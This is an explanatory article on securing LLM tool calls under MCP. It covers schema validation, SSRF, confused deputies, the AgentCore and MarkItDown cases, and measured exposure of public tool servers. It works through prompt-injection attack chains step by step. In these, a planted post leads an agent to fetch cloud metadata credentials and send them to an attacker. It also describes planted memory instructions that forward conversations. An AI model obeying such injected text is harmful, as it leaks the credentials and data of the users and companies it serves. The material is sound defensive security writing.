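# Validating and sandboxing the tools that language models call

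## How a language model's tool call becomes an action

A tool call is a structured message in which a language model names a function for software to run and supplies its arguments. A language model on its own only produces text, so developers who want one to look up an order, search a database or send an email write a function for the job, describe it to the model, and run it whenever the model's output names it. The function can use whatever files, network access and passwords the developer has given it. Validating a tool call means checking the arguments before anything acts on them. Sandboxing a tool means running it in an environment that limits which files, processes, system calls and networks it can use, so that a bad argument does less damage if it gets past the checks.

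### One call from start to finish

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes five steps. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application executes the call. It then sends the output to the model in a second request. The model returns either a final answer or more tool calls, which the application handles the same way.

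Each tool on the list comes with a schema, a machine-readable statement of the arguments it accepts and their types. The definition below is for an invented tool that downloads a web page, and it follows the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that many applications now use to discover and call tools.

```json
{
  "name": "fetch_page",
  "description": "Download a web page and return its text.",
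  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "url": { "type": "string" },
      "max_chars": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["url"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A call to this tool looks as follows, leaving out some version information that the protocol requires on every request.

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
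  "params": {
    "name": "fetch_page",
    "arguments": {
      "url": "https://example.com/news",
      "max_chars": 5000
    }
  }
}
```

The model supplies only the name and the two arguments. The application adds the rest and sends the message to the tool server, the program that receives a tool call and carries it out. In a small application, the tool server may be just a function in the same codebase.

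Several details of the loop matter for security. The model receives tool definitions as text, which OpenAI inserts into the system message (the block of instructions that precedes the conversation) and charges for as input. Whoever writes a tool's name and description can therefore influence whether the model chooses it. The model also returns the arguments as text, encoded in JSON (a common format for named values), and the application has to parse them before using them. One response may contain no calls, one or several, and OpenAI advises developers to write code that handles several.

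An application may show the user a tool call and wait for consent before executing it. *MCP Tools*, a security article by Beretta, Carlock and Pease from the software company Elastic, describes this step as optional and adds that users of agents (applications in which a model makes many calls in a row towards a goal) now tend to accept calls wholesale. When users do this, the software has to catch any bad arguments in the calls.

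The result of the call then enters the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to generate its next output. If `fetch_page` returns a page that a stranger wrote, the stranger's words are now in the same context as the user's request and can influence the arguments of the next call. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a security survey of tool servers on the public internet, traces several classes of vulnerability to this link between natural-language text and the code that runs afterwards.

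### From function calling to a shared protocol

OpenAI introduced function calling on 13 June 2023, with versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to detect when a function was needed and to answer with matching JSON. The same day, the software developer Willison (2023) explained that the model returns a description of a function and "your code executes the function". OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) included examples involving sensitive systems. One turned a question about a firm's top customers into a call to an internal API, a service meant only for trusted programs or programs inside the network. Another passed a database query as a single free-text argument. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that untrusted data in a tool's output can instruct the model to take unintended actions, and recommended using trusted tools and asking the user before any step with real-world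 effects.

At that stage every application needed its own connector for every service. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to replace those connectors with one standard. Its announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, came with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, the Postgres database and other services. Adoption has been fast, and in July 2026 the project's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month across their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds inflate this count, so it is a poor guide to the number of users, but it does show how much software now includes the protocol. Most of the weaknesses are older than MCP, and Beretta and colleagues point out that many apply equally to tools that do not use it.

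Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application in which the user works, such as a coding assistant. It coordinates the model, handles consent and enforces security policy. One or more clients run inside the host, and each connects to exactly one server. The server offers the tools and carries out the calls. The design keeps the full conversation with the host and gives each server only the context it needs. This protects the user's privacy from the server but limits validation, because a server that receives a `url` has no record of the request that led to it and so cannot judge whether the user wanted that page.

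The Model Context Protocol no longer has an opening handshake or sessions that tie a series of calls together (*Key Changes*, 2026), so older descriptions of the connection are out of date. A server that has to store data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now issues an identifier, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. The server therefore relies more on fields that the model fills in.

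### Local and remote servers

MCP servers run in two places, and the place determines whose authority a bad argument can borrow.

A local server usually communicates by stdio, a program's standard input and output streams. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the client launches the server as a subprocess, writes messages to its input and reads replies from its output. The server that gives Anthropic's desktop application access to the user's files works this way. Padilla notes that such a server runs under the user's own identity and inherits the user's files and process environment. Remote networks cannot reach it directly, but if it executes a harmful argument, it does so with nearly all of the user's permissions on that machine.

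A remote server is a continuously running web service that listens for HTTP requests at a single address. It runs with its operator's credentials and network access, so it may be able to reach internal APIs and the cloud provider's metadata service, which provides configuration and temporary credentials. Common hosting platforms give each server a public hostname and leave authentication to the developer, so a server whose developer adds none accepts calls from anyone.

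Some developers run a tool server on their own computer but connect to it over HTTP instead of stdio. A website in the user's browser may then be able to reach the server through DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain name starts to point at the user's own machine. To keep strangers from calling local tools, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to check the `Origin` header, which identifies the site a request comes from, and recommends that local servers listen only on the machine's loopback address.

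### Where bad arguments come from

Models make simple mistakes in tool calls, such as omitting a required field, writing a date in the wrong format or producing an identifier that does not exist. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers report these input errors in the tool's result so that the model can correct the arguments and retry. Such mistakes can cause harm even when nobody intends it. For example, a refund tool that receives the wrong account number will pay the wrong person.

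A hostile user can deliberately give the model a harmful value to put in a tool call. For example, someone talking to a shop's support assistant can give another customer's order number, or ask for a page at an address inside the shop's network. If the model complies, it copies the value into a call, and the application passes it to a tool that the user could not contact directly. The attack requires no special access and may require no technical skill.

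In prompt injection, an attacker who is not the user puts text in a page, file or message, and the model takes it as an instruction. Beretta and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs in which a developer had connected an assistant to a GitHub account with both public and private code repositories. An attacker filed an issue, a kind of public comment, that asked for information about the project's author and said the author did not care about privacy. When the developer told the assistant to check open issues, it read the comment, queried the private repositories and put what it found into a public proposal for changes. Calls were set to "always allow", so the developer was not asked to confirm any of these steps. Attackers can also hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before any call takes place.

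Some callers bypass the model and send requests directly to the server. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a tutorial from the security-testing software company PortSwigger, treats an MCP server as an ordinary web API that accepts requests from any client able to send them. An attacker can learn which tools are available by sending a standard request, `tools/list`, which returns their names, descriptions and schemas. Padilla bases a threat model on such a caller, an outsider with no credentials or source code who tries to reach the systems behind the server.

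Better training, firmer instructions to the model and filters on the conversation may reduce the bad arguments that come from mistakes, hostile users and injected text, but they have no effect on someone who writes the JSON by hand and sends it directly to the tool server. A check in the server applies to every argument, whatever its source, so a developer should treat the model's output as untrusted input even when the model is very reliable. A stdio server is less exposed to direct callers because only the host writes to its input, but it can still receive bad arguments from the other three sources.

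### Malformed calls and unsafe calls

Developers commonly use "malformed tool call" for two problems that need different fixes. Strictly speaking, a malformed call has arguments that break the tool's schema. An unsafe call satisfies the schema but contains a value that makes the tool do something its designer did not intend.

| Arguments | Fits the schema? | Kind of call |
|---|---|---|
| `max_chars` is 5000; `url` is missing | No | Malformed |
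| `url` is a news site; `max_chars` is the word "many" | No | Malformed |
| `url` is a news site; `max_chars` is 5000 | Yes | Ordinary |
| `url` is the company's internal billing service; `max_chars` is 5000 | Yes | Unsafe |

A general-purpose validator catches the errors in the first two rows by comparing the arguments with the schema. Developers can also prevent most such errors with strict decoding, which restricts the model's output to text that fits the schema. OpenAI recommends always turning it on, since without it a model's adherence to the schema is only "best effort". Neither measure stops the call in the last row, because the internal address is a string, as the schema requires.

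Catching an unsafe call requires knowing what the tool does with the value. If the tool passes it to a shell (the program that runs text commands) or to a database, the danger is injection, in which the shell or database executes an argument as code instead of treating it as data. Beretta and colleagues describe a tool whose only argument is a string that it passes to the shell, so any command satisfies its schema. Similarly, any query satisfies the schema in OpenAI's 2023 database example, which accepts the query as free text.

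If the tool uses the value as an address, the danger is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which someone makes a server send a request to an address that they could not reach themselves or should not choose. Mohiuddin's Internet-Draft (a working document for internet standards) on MCP security cites public bug reports about page-fetching servers in MCP's own repository. In those reports, the servers pass a URL argument to the HTTP client without checking the IP address it resolves to.

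An unsafe value can look normal. A basket identifier that belongs to another customer has the right type and length and refers to a real basket, so the server can detect the problem only by looking up who owns the basket. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, authenticated servers should therefore check on every call that the caller is authorized to use such an identifier. The same specification requires servers to "validate all tool inputs", which a developer could easily take to mean only schema validation.

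Whether a call is malformed depends on the schema. If the designer of `fetch_page` had replaced the free-form `url` with a choice of three named news sites, a call with the billing address would have been malformed, and any validator would have refused it. Narrower schemas allow fewer unsafe calls, but a tool meant to open arbitrary web pages cannot be limited to a short list of sites.

### The confused deputy

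Unsafe calls do harm because the tool can do things that the person who chose its arguments cannot. Security engineers call such a tool a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. This can happen even when every program works as its developer wrote it. Suppose an outsider cannot reach the billing service but `fetch_page` can. If the outsider supplies the service's URL, `fetch_page` sends the request, and the service replies because the request came from a machine inside the network.

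Schneider argues in *Why MCP security is different* that MCP invites this problem because the protocol does not inherently carry the user's identity from the host to the server, so a privileged server acts without identifying the user it is acting for. The tool-call message does lack a field for the user's identity, but a remote server can still require an access token with each request and tie the call to an account. The Model Context Protocol specification also lets servers vary the list of tools according to the caller's authorization. The project's *Security best practices* uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for attacks on MCP servers that act as proxies to another company's service. The broader meaning is more useful here because it also covers the simple fetch tool.

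A tool call can serve an attacker even when it comes from a legitimate user's account. In the GitHub demonstration, the assistant used the developer's own valid access, and the developer was entitled to read every repository it opened. Each call fitted its schema and would have passed an ownership check. The attacker gained the use of the developer's authority through text that the model read, before any server was involved. Beretta and colleagues therefore describe the case as a flaw in architecture and permissions, not a bug in GitHub's server or in the model. If the assistant's credentials had covered only the public repository, it would have had nothing private to publish.

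## How one tool call reaches an internal API, step by step

Suppose a software company runs a documentation assistant on a virtual machine rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Customers type questions on a public website. The assistant answers from the product manuals and from other web pages, which it downloads with the `fetch_page` tool described above. The tool server runs on the same machine as the rest of the application. The machine has a role, which is a named set of permissions that lets programs on it use other AWS services without a stored password. This role can read the company's file storage and its store of secrets. No customer should be able to use the role, but one or two unsafe tool calls can let a customer do so.

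### An attack on the documentation assistant

A customer asks how to connect the product to a database, and the model calls `fetch_page` to read a public forum thread about this. Someone has written in the thread that the correct settings are at 169.254.169.254 and that assistants should look there before answering. On an AWS machine, that is the address of the metadata service.

The model treats the post as an instruction and emits a second call with the address as its `url`. The schema only requires a string, so the call passes validation. A model may well refuse to fetch this particular address, since it appears in many security articles. But an attacker can use an ordinary-looking domain name that points to the same address, so the company cannot rely on a refusal.

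If the URL contains a hostname, the tool server looks up its IP address, then opens a connection. The connection starts on the company's own machine, so a firewall that keeps outsiders out of the network doesn't block it. A request to the metadata service doesn't even cross the network. AWS's security bulletin *IMDS impersonation* (2025) explains that such calls "never leave the EC2 instance" (a virtual machine rented from AWS).

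The metadata service responds as it would to any program on the machine. In its older version, one request returns the name of the role and another returns temporary credentials for it, so the attacker may need the model to make two calls. The tool server passes the responses back as if they were web pages, and the credentials enter the model's context.

The attacker who wrote the forum post doesn't have the credentials yet, because they are in someone else's conversation. To get them, the attacker can put an instruction in the post telling the model to fetch a page on the attacker's site and include the credentials in the address. A hostile customer can get the credentials more easily, by typing the metadata address into the chat and reading the assistant's reply.

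The attacker then uses the credentials on their own computer. AWS normally accepts them from anywhere until they expire some hours later, so the attacker no longer needs the assistant, and the tool server's checks no longer apply. The attacker can read the company's files and secrets, and the secrets may include passwords for its internal APIs. If one of those APIs accepts connections only from inside the network, the attacker also needs a way in, which `fetch_page` may provide.

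| Step | Condition that must hold | Control that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text suggests an address | The model reads text that an outsider can write | Restrict the pages, files and messages that the assistant reads |
| The model emits a call that fits the schema | The schema accepts any address | Replace the free-form address with a choice of named sites |
| The tool server connects from inside the network | Neither the server nor the network restricts the destination | Check the resolved IP address before connecting; add egress control |
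| The metadata service answers | It accepts version 1 requests, or the caller can make the requests that version 2 needs | Require version 2, or turn the service off if no program needs it |
| Credentials enter the model's context and leave it | The tool returns the raw response, and the attacker can read the answer or trigger another call | Return only the expected kind of content; restrict where later calls can send data |
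| The attacker uses the credentials on other APIs | The role has permissions worth stealing | Give the role only the permissions that the assistant needs |

Breaking any one of these conditions stops this attack, but some controls are more dependable than others. The assistant exists to read pages that strangers wrote, so the company can do little about the first condition except watch for suspicious prompts. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata*, written for AWS's agent-hosting service, flags callers' prompts that mention the metadata service or AWS keys. A similar rule for the documentation assistant would catch a careless hostile customer but would probably miss the forum post, which reaches the model in a tool's result. An address check, a metadata setting and a narrow role all work regardless of what the model has read.

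### Versions 1 and 2 of the metadata service

Programs on a cloud machine need credentials to use other cloud services. AWS creates credentials that last a few hours and serves them at a fixed address that works only from the machine itself. This way, developers don't have to store a permanent password in the code, where anyone who copied the code would get it.

Version 1 of the service answers a plain GET request, the kind a browser sends to open a page, as long as it comes from the machine. It requires no password or special header (a named line of extra information in a request). Accepting every such request was reasonable while the operator's own programs chose every address they contacted. That is no longer true with `fetch_page`, and its requests look the same as any other program's.

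Version 2 adds a step. A program first sends a PUT request, which web clients normally use to store data and which a page-fetching tool has no reason to send. A header in this request states how long the program wants access, up to six hours. The service returns a session token, and the program has to include the token in a header of every later request. (The temporary credentials also include something called a session token, but the two are unrelated.)

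Since `fetch_page` always sends GET requests and has no argument for headers, it can neither obtain the token nor present it. For this reason, *AgentCorruption* (2026), an article on the Italian technology blog Spcnet.it, describes version 2 as much harder to exploit through simple SSRF or prompt injection. The protection disappears if the machine also accepts version 1, because the attacker can use that instead, so an administrator has to make version 2 compulsory.

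Version 2 also has a hop limit. Every router that forwards a network packet reduces a counter in it, and routers discard the packet when the counter reaches zero. The metadata service sets this counter on the response that contains the token, usually to one, so the token cannot travel past the machine that asked for it. The limit is useful when a misconfigured router or proxy forwards requests for other computers. It does not stop a tool server that runs directly on the machine from getting the token, because there is no router between that server and the metadata service. A container, which packages a program with its own files and network settings, often adds a hop, so a limit of one can keep a containerised tool server from getting a token. Operators who want their containers to have credentials tend to raise the limit to two, which removes this protection.

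The metadata services of Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure require a fixed header on each request, which stops `fetch_page`. But the header is public knowledge, so a tool that lets its caller add headers can supply it.

### Tools that can satisfy version 2

Some developers give a model one general tool for web requests, with arguments for the method, headers and body, because such a tool can work with almost any API. It can also meet every requirement of version 2. The model sends the PUT request in one call, gets the session token in the result, and copies the token into a header of the next call. Agents routinely carry values from one result to the next call, so version 2 does little more than make the attacker use one extra call.

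A tool that runs code can do the same, since a few lines of code can make both requests. In *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, examines this on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's managed service for running agents. AgentCore runs each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine that separates it from other agents. Inside the microVM, a metadata service provides the credentials of the agent's role. According to BeyondTrust, an attacker who holds one particular permission in the AWS account can read the credentials of any such role without involving the agent or the model.

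The attacker can sometimes run code without permission to do so. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports two flaws that BeyondTrust found in a helper function that installs software packages in AgentCore's Code Interpreter, a sandbox for running code. The function takes package names as an argument, and BeyondTrust's researchers wrote a name that the sandbox's shell executed as a command. They used the command to read the role's temporary credentials. AWS tightened the validation, but the researchers bypassed the new rule too. AWS fixed this second flaw in version 1.18.1 of its software kit.

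The attack exposed the credentials without breaking the microVM's isolation, because the metadata service is available inside the microVM, where legitimate code needs it. The attack worked only if input that an attacker could influence reached the helper, the software kit was a vulnerable version, and the interpreter had a role attached. BeyondTrust therefore recommends attaching no role if the code doesn't need AWS, so that there are no credentials to read even if every other check fails.

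*Sandboxed to Compromised*, by the cloud security company Sonrai Security, describes an earlier, similar finding in an interpreter that could not reach the open internet. The interpreter could still read from S3, AWS's file storage, through the ordinary S3 API, so the researchers concluded that the role's credentials had to be somewhere inside. The network restrictions kept the interpreter from contacting other AWS services, but someone who copied the credentials out could use them from elsewhere on any of those services that the role had permission to access.

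### The AgentCore case

Zenity Labs, the research group at the security company Zenity, carried out the whole attack on AgentCore. It reported the attack to AWS on 25 December 2025 and presented it publicly at a conference in Toronto on 8 October 2026, under the name AgentCorruption. Zenity wrote in the headline of its press release that one prompt could take over every AgentCore agent "within an AWS account and region". Some coverage shortened this to every agent in a region, which is misleading because the researchers reached the other agents of one customer, and the reports do not describe access to other customers' accounts.

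The first half of the attack closely resembled the one on the documentation assistant. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), a news summary, identifies the entry point as an agent built with the Strands framework and its web tool. The researchers prompted the agent to request the metadata address, and it returned its role's temporary credentials. Spcnet.it gives a customer-support chatbot as an example of an agent exposed this way. The attack needed no further bug in the application, because AgentCore used version 1 and its microVMs did not block the request.

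What made the case serious was the role. AgentCore's default role covered all AgentCore resources in the account and region, when it could have covered only the agent that used it. With the stolen credentials, the researchers could:

- list the other agents, including internal ones, and send them requests;
- read their active sessions and stored conversations;
- download their container images and, with them, their source code;
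- read API keys and access tokens in AWS Secrets Manager and in other agents' settings.

They could also change what an agent stored in its long-term memory. Spcnet.it describes a demonstration in which they planted instructions that made an agent forward future conversations to an address they controlled. Those instructions would have kept working after AWS or the customer revoked the stolen credentials, so anyone cleaning up after such an attack has to inspect the agents' memories as well as replace the credentials.

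AWS fixed the two parts of the problem many months apart. The cybersecurity news site SC Media, summarising a report in The Register, says that AgentCore used only version 2 of MMDS, the metadata service inside the microVMs, by February 2026, while the excessive permissions remained until at least September 2026. In between, `fetch_page` and similar tools could no longer collect the credentials, but anyone who obtained them another way, such as through the package-name flaw, could have used the same broad permissions. Spcnet.it describes version 2 as the default for new deployments, so companies with older deployments should check their settings. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* automates this check.

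The broad permissions were public knowledge well before September. In April 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reported that AgentCore's starter toolkit created roles with account-wide privileges. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, AWS replied that such roles "should never be used in a production system". The advice is sound, but the toolkit created the roles automatically, and a developer in a hurry has little reason to replace a role that works.

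The security company Mitigant separately demonstrated the consequences in *AgentCore or AgentSore*. One agent used its wildcard permissions, which cover every resource of a kind, to read another agent's conversation history in a single request. The only other thing it needed was the identifier of that agent's memory, which it found in a file from that agent's container. Every request looked legitimate, so a defender would have found little evidence of the attack in the logs.

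Most of these accounts come from companies that sell security products, which have an interest in dramatic findings. The main facts still look solid, because three research groups independently found that one agent's role could reach other agents, and AWS changed both the metadata setting and the default role. Nobody has reported a real attack that used the AgentCore flaws.

Attackers try the same technique elsewhere. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports on a campaign that Amazon's decoy servers recorded from October to mid-November 2026. The attackers used AI agents to search publicly accessible AI applications for credentials, and some of their attempts used SSRF to reach cloud metadata services. Amazon could not verify every outcome, so the records are evidence of attempts but not a reliable measure of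 how many succeeded.

### The MarkItDown case

The MCP server for Microsoft's MarkItDown offers a tool, `convert_to_markdown`, that takes a document's address and returns its text as Markdown. The security company Bishop Fox reports that researchers found in January 2026 that the tool accepted any address, including internal ones. On an AWS machine, a caller could give it the address of the metadata service and receive the credentials for the machine's role as converted text.

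Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* adds that the call works only if the machine is using version 1. If version 2 were required, the same call would fail, because a document converter sends plain requests. Bishop Fox also notes that the damage depends on the role's privileges. The flaw can lead to the loss of an entire cloud account or do little harm. The machine's administrator controls both the version and the privileges, so nobody can judge the flaw's severity on a particular machine from MarkItDown's code alone.

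AgentCore's flaws were in the platform, whereas MarkItDown's were in an ordinary tool that anyone can install. The tool accepts an address and converts the content at that address, as its schema describes, which makes it harder to agree on whether there is a bug at all.

Another report on the same server led to the same disagreement. OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft* found that any program on a developer's computer could request files from a running MarkItDown server, including encryption keys and AWS credentials. Microsoft rejected the report and said that the server was working as intended, according to OX Security's *MCP Security Alert*.

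Microsoft's objection is reasonable if the other program already runs as the same user as the server, because it could then usually open the files itself. The objection is much weaker if the program has fewer permissions than the server, for example because it runs in its own sandbox, since the server then becomes a confused deputy. OX classes the flaw as a privilege escalation, which fits the second case.

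### Internal services without a cloud

Now suppose the company moves the documentation assistant to a server in its own building. The new machine has no metadata service and no role, but `fetch_page` can still reach the rest of the office network. A billing service on that network, like the one in the confused-deputy example, shows invoices to anyone who connects. Its developers left out a login because they assumed only staff could reach it.

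The attack becomes shorter because a single call brings the invoices into the model's context. The attacker needs no credentials, so requiring version 2 or narrowing a cloud role would make no difference. The company can check the tool's destinations and restrict them with egress control, as before. It can also add a login to the billing service, which would guard against every other program on the network too.

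The attacker does have to know or guess the address. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026) shows how a tool can help. It concerns auth-fetch-mcp, an MCP server whose `auth_fetch` tool opened any URL the caller supplied. A caller could try one address after another in the ranges reserved for internal networks, and each successful call returned the page's contents. The advisory also covers loopback addresses, through which a machine connects to itself. Developers often leave services there without a password because only programs on the same machine can connect, but the tool server is one of those programs.

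### Whether the tool returns the response

In all of these examples the tool returns what it received. Other tools report only success or failure, such as one that checks whether a link works or notifies another system that a task has finished. Security engineers call SSRF in such a tool "blind SSRF" because the attacker can make the server send a request but cannot read the response.

An attacker using blind SSRF can't steal credentials in the simplest way, because the credentials never reach the model's context, but the attack is still useful in two ways. A request can make some internal services act, for example by restarting a job or deleting a record, even if nobody reads the reply. The attacker can also learn which internal addresses are in use, because a connection that a machine refuses at once looks different from one that times out. A detailed error message in the tool's result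 reveals this difference. A tool can prevent much of this leak by returning the same short message for every failed connection, although the response time may still differ.

Tools that fetch pages for a model are rarely blind, because their purpose is to return the text. *CVE-2025-5276* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a typical flaw in mcp-markdownify-server, a separate program from MarkItDown. An attacker can write a prompt that makes the host application call one of three conversion tools, and can then read the responses. Having the model summarise pages before showing them to the user would not make such a tool blind, because a summary can contain a password as easily as the full page.

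SSRF that looks blind in one tool may also expose the response when the agent has other tools. Besides `auth_fetch`, the server in GitLab's advisory had a `download_media` tool, which saved the response in a folder that the caller chose. If the agent also has a tool for reading files, a second call can read the credentials from the saved response into the model's context. To determine whether SSRF in one tool is blind, a developer therefore has to consider every tool the agent can use.

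## How often deployed tools are exposed

Published estimates of the share of MCP servers with a serious flaw range from well under 1% to more than 80%. Some studies contact live servers, while others analyze source code on GitHub, and they define a flaw differently. Almost all of them cover public servers, because those are the ones researchers can find. The estimates are therefore weak evidence about the functions that companies write for their own applications.

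### Live servers on the internet

Padilla scanned the internet for MCP servers four times in July 2026. A program collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, directories of MCP servers and search engines for internet-connected machines. It sent each address an MCP handshake and confirmed 640 live servers in total. Padilla then tested 414 of them (65%) with automated calls. The others rejected the probes, sent replies the test program could not use, or went offline before the test.

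The program flagged 29 of the 414 servers for SSRF (7.0%) and 38 for command injection (9.2%), a category that here includes SQL injection. It relied partly on indirect signs, such as an unusually slow reply or an error message that revealed how the server had interpreted the input. Padilla reviewed the strongest findings by hand and filed 68 security advisories (formal notices of a flaw). The paper doesn't report how many of the 29 SSRF flags this review confirmed, and it advises readers to treat the program's counts as estimates.

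Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth, the standard system through which a user grants an application limited access to an account. A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token, so its tools are not necessarily open to anyone. In the third scan, Padilla found that 106 of 464 servers (22.8%) let anyone call a tool without credentials.

In a larger survey, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified 7,973 live servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.5%) required no credentials and another 2,312 used a fixed token or API key, so 69.5% had no OAuth. Their sample has a larger share of completely open servers than Padilla's but a smaller share without OAuth. Padilla's sampling method may explain part of the second difference, because servers with working authentication are more likely to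 refuse a stranger's probes, and those that refused are not among the 414. Padilla's 91.8% is therefore probably too high for live servers in general.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations that did not appear to hold sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database intended for internal use. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers don't say how many servers they examined, so this case can't show how common such exposures are.

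The researchers also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common kind, which affected 96.6% of these servers, was in the feature that lets new client programs register automatically. But the 119 are only 4.9% of the 2,428 OAuth servers in the survey. Strict enterprise access controls prevented testing of another 316, so the tested group lacks some of the best-protected servers. The flaws affect who can call a tool and don't show whether the tool checks its arguments.

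Some tools are dangerous to leave open even if they work as designed. Padilla counted 687 tools that offered to run shell commands without requiring credentials. An attacker who finds one doesn't need an injection flaw to send it commands. One server can offer many such tools, so 687 is not a count of servers. In the third scan, 41 of 464 servers (8.8%) received the highest severity rating, which the paper associates with open shell access. The tests identified these tools mainly from their names, descriptions and schemas, and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands. They don't show how much damage a command could do on each server, which depends on what the tool's sandbox allows, if it has one.

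The set of reachable servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that answered on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Only 9 of the 41 most severely rated servers (22%) disappeared in that time. Padilla suggests that the most dangerous servers stay online longer because people use them in real work. That is plausible, but a sample of 41 servers over three days is weak evidence for it.

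### What an 11.9-second delay can prove

The SSRF case that Padilla describes in detail involves epwforge, a document-processing server. Its `fetch_url` tool accepted any address, much like `fetch_page`. When Padilla gave it the address of the AWS metadata service, the reply took 11.9 seconds, versus 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the metadata service and that, by implication, cloud credentials were accessible.

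The delay supports only part of this conclusion. It suggests that something tried to connect to the address, so the tool probably didn't refuse it. But a working metadata service answers almost at once, since the request never leaves the machine. Even a service that requires version 2 would quickly reject a request without a token. A wait of nearly 12 seconds looks more like a connection attempt that got no reply, which the tool abandoned after a time limit or several retries. The hosting platform may block the address, or the machine may have no metadata service. The tool might also pass addresses to another company's page-fetching service, so the connection would start outside the server's own network.

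The baseline makes the result harder to interpret. The paper describes the 0.3-second request in one passage as going to an unreachable address and in another as benign. If it went to an ordinary web page, the comparison shows only that the page loaded faster than the metadata address. The researcher deliberately retrieved no text from the metadata service, which was the responsible choice on someone else's server, but this leaves no response text to resolve the ambiguity.

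A tester would need three pieces of evidence to show that credentials were reachable: that the metadata service answered, that it accepted the kind of request the tool can send, and that the machine had a role attached. Recognisable metadata in the response, such as the machine's identifier, would show that the service answered. A request arriving at a web server the tester controls would show only that the tool contacts addresses chosen by its caller. Padilla's program checked the response for metadata, but it also accepted a delay of more than five seconds over the baseline as confirmation, so some of the 29 SSRF flags may be based on timing alone.

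epwforge could still have been unsafe, because a tool that fetches any address can reach other internal services. The fix limited it to approved domains. Padilla's SQL injection case has stronger evidence. In lectorium-corpus-mcp, a document-search server, a search text containing an always-true database condition produced a much larger response than a normal search, as you would expect if the database had executed the text as part of its query.

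### Flaws in open-source servers

Researchers can examine many more servers through their source code than they could safely test on the internet, but automated reviewers report far more suspected flaws than real ones. In *Hunt Them All*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser measured this gap for their own method. They used AI agents to audit more than 19,000 public repositories of MCP servers and did not count missing authentication as a vulnerability.

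The first agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 to a stricter agent, which kept 438. They reviewed those by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable, or 4.1% of the 2,287 sampled. SQL injection made up 26% of the confirmed flaws, and remote code execution, often through injected shell commands, made up another 22.5%. Many of the rejected flags looked like vulnerabilities only out of context. For example, the agent reported SQL injection that let a caller change a database the server already allowed callers to change.

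Oliveira and Fiser then multiplied 4.1% by 19,000 repositories and estimated that about 770 were vulnerable, with a range of 600 to 1,650. But 4.1% is a share of flags, not of repositories. Applied to the roughly 15,000 flags that the sample was drawn from, it gives about 610 exploitable flaws. The 93 confirmed flaws were in 68 repositories, so at the same ratio 610 flaws would be in about 450, or a little over 2% of the total. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 1,849 sampled flags that the stricter agent had rejected.

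A follow-up to the same audit, TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, reports a much higher figure. It matched the audit's findings with 9,695 servers listed in public directories and found security issues in 2,259 of them (23.3%), including 422 cases of SSRF and 476 of command injection. The article calls these issues confirmed but doesn't say that anyone checked each one by hand, and only about one in 25 flags in the earlier sample had survived such a check. The 23.3% is therefore better read as the share of servers with at least one suspected flaw. Including servers that only lacked authentication raises the share to 60.2%.

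TrendAI also found little relationship between the average number of issues and a server's popularity, development activity or verification status. If most of the issues are false alarms, this result doesn't show that popular and unpopular servers have equally many real flaws. Still, it gives buyers no reason to rely on stars or a verification badge instead of checking the code.

Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, ran servers' code to test whether suspected flaws had any effect. They first used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find paths from a tool's arguments to functions that run commands, open addresses or access files. They then started the server, connected a model to it, and repeatedly rewrote a prompt until the model's tool call triggered the flaw or the attempts ran out. They counted a flaw only if the call had a visible effect. They confirmed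 106 previously unknown flaws in 39,884 repositories, so at most 0.27% of the repositories had one of these flaws.

One of the confirmed flaws was in bytebot, a popular program that lets an agent operate a computer. Its file-writing tool inserted the destination path into a shell command that ran with full administrator rights, so a crafted path could make the shell run a different command. The schema described the path as ordinary text, so the flaw wasn't visible there.

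The 0.27% is a minimum because Sun and colleagues looked for only three kinds of flaw (command injection, SSRF and path traversal, in which a file path leads outside the folder a tool should use) and left out tools whose purpose is to run commands. They also made the attack harder by sending every value through a model, which often corrected values that looked wrong. For one tool in the context-sync server, the model kept neutralising the quotation mark the attack needed, and the researchers succeeded only after eight rounds. Someone who sends calls directly to a server does not face this obstacle.

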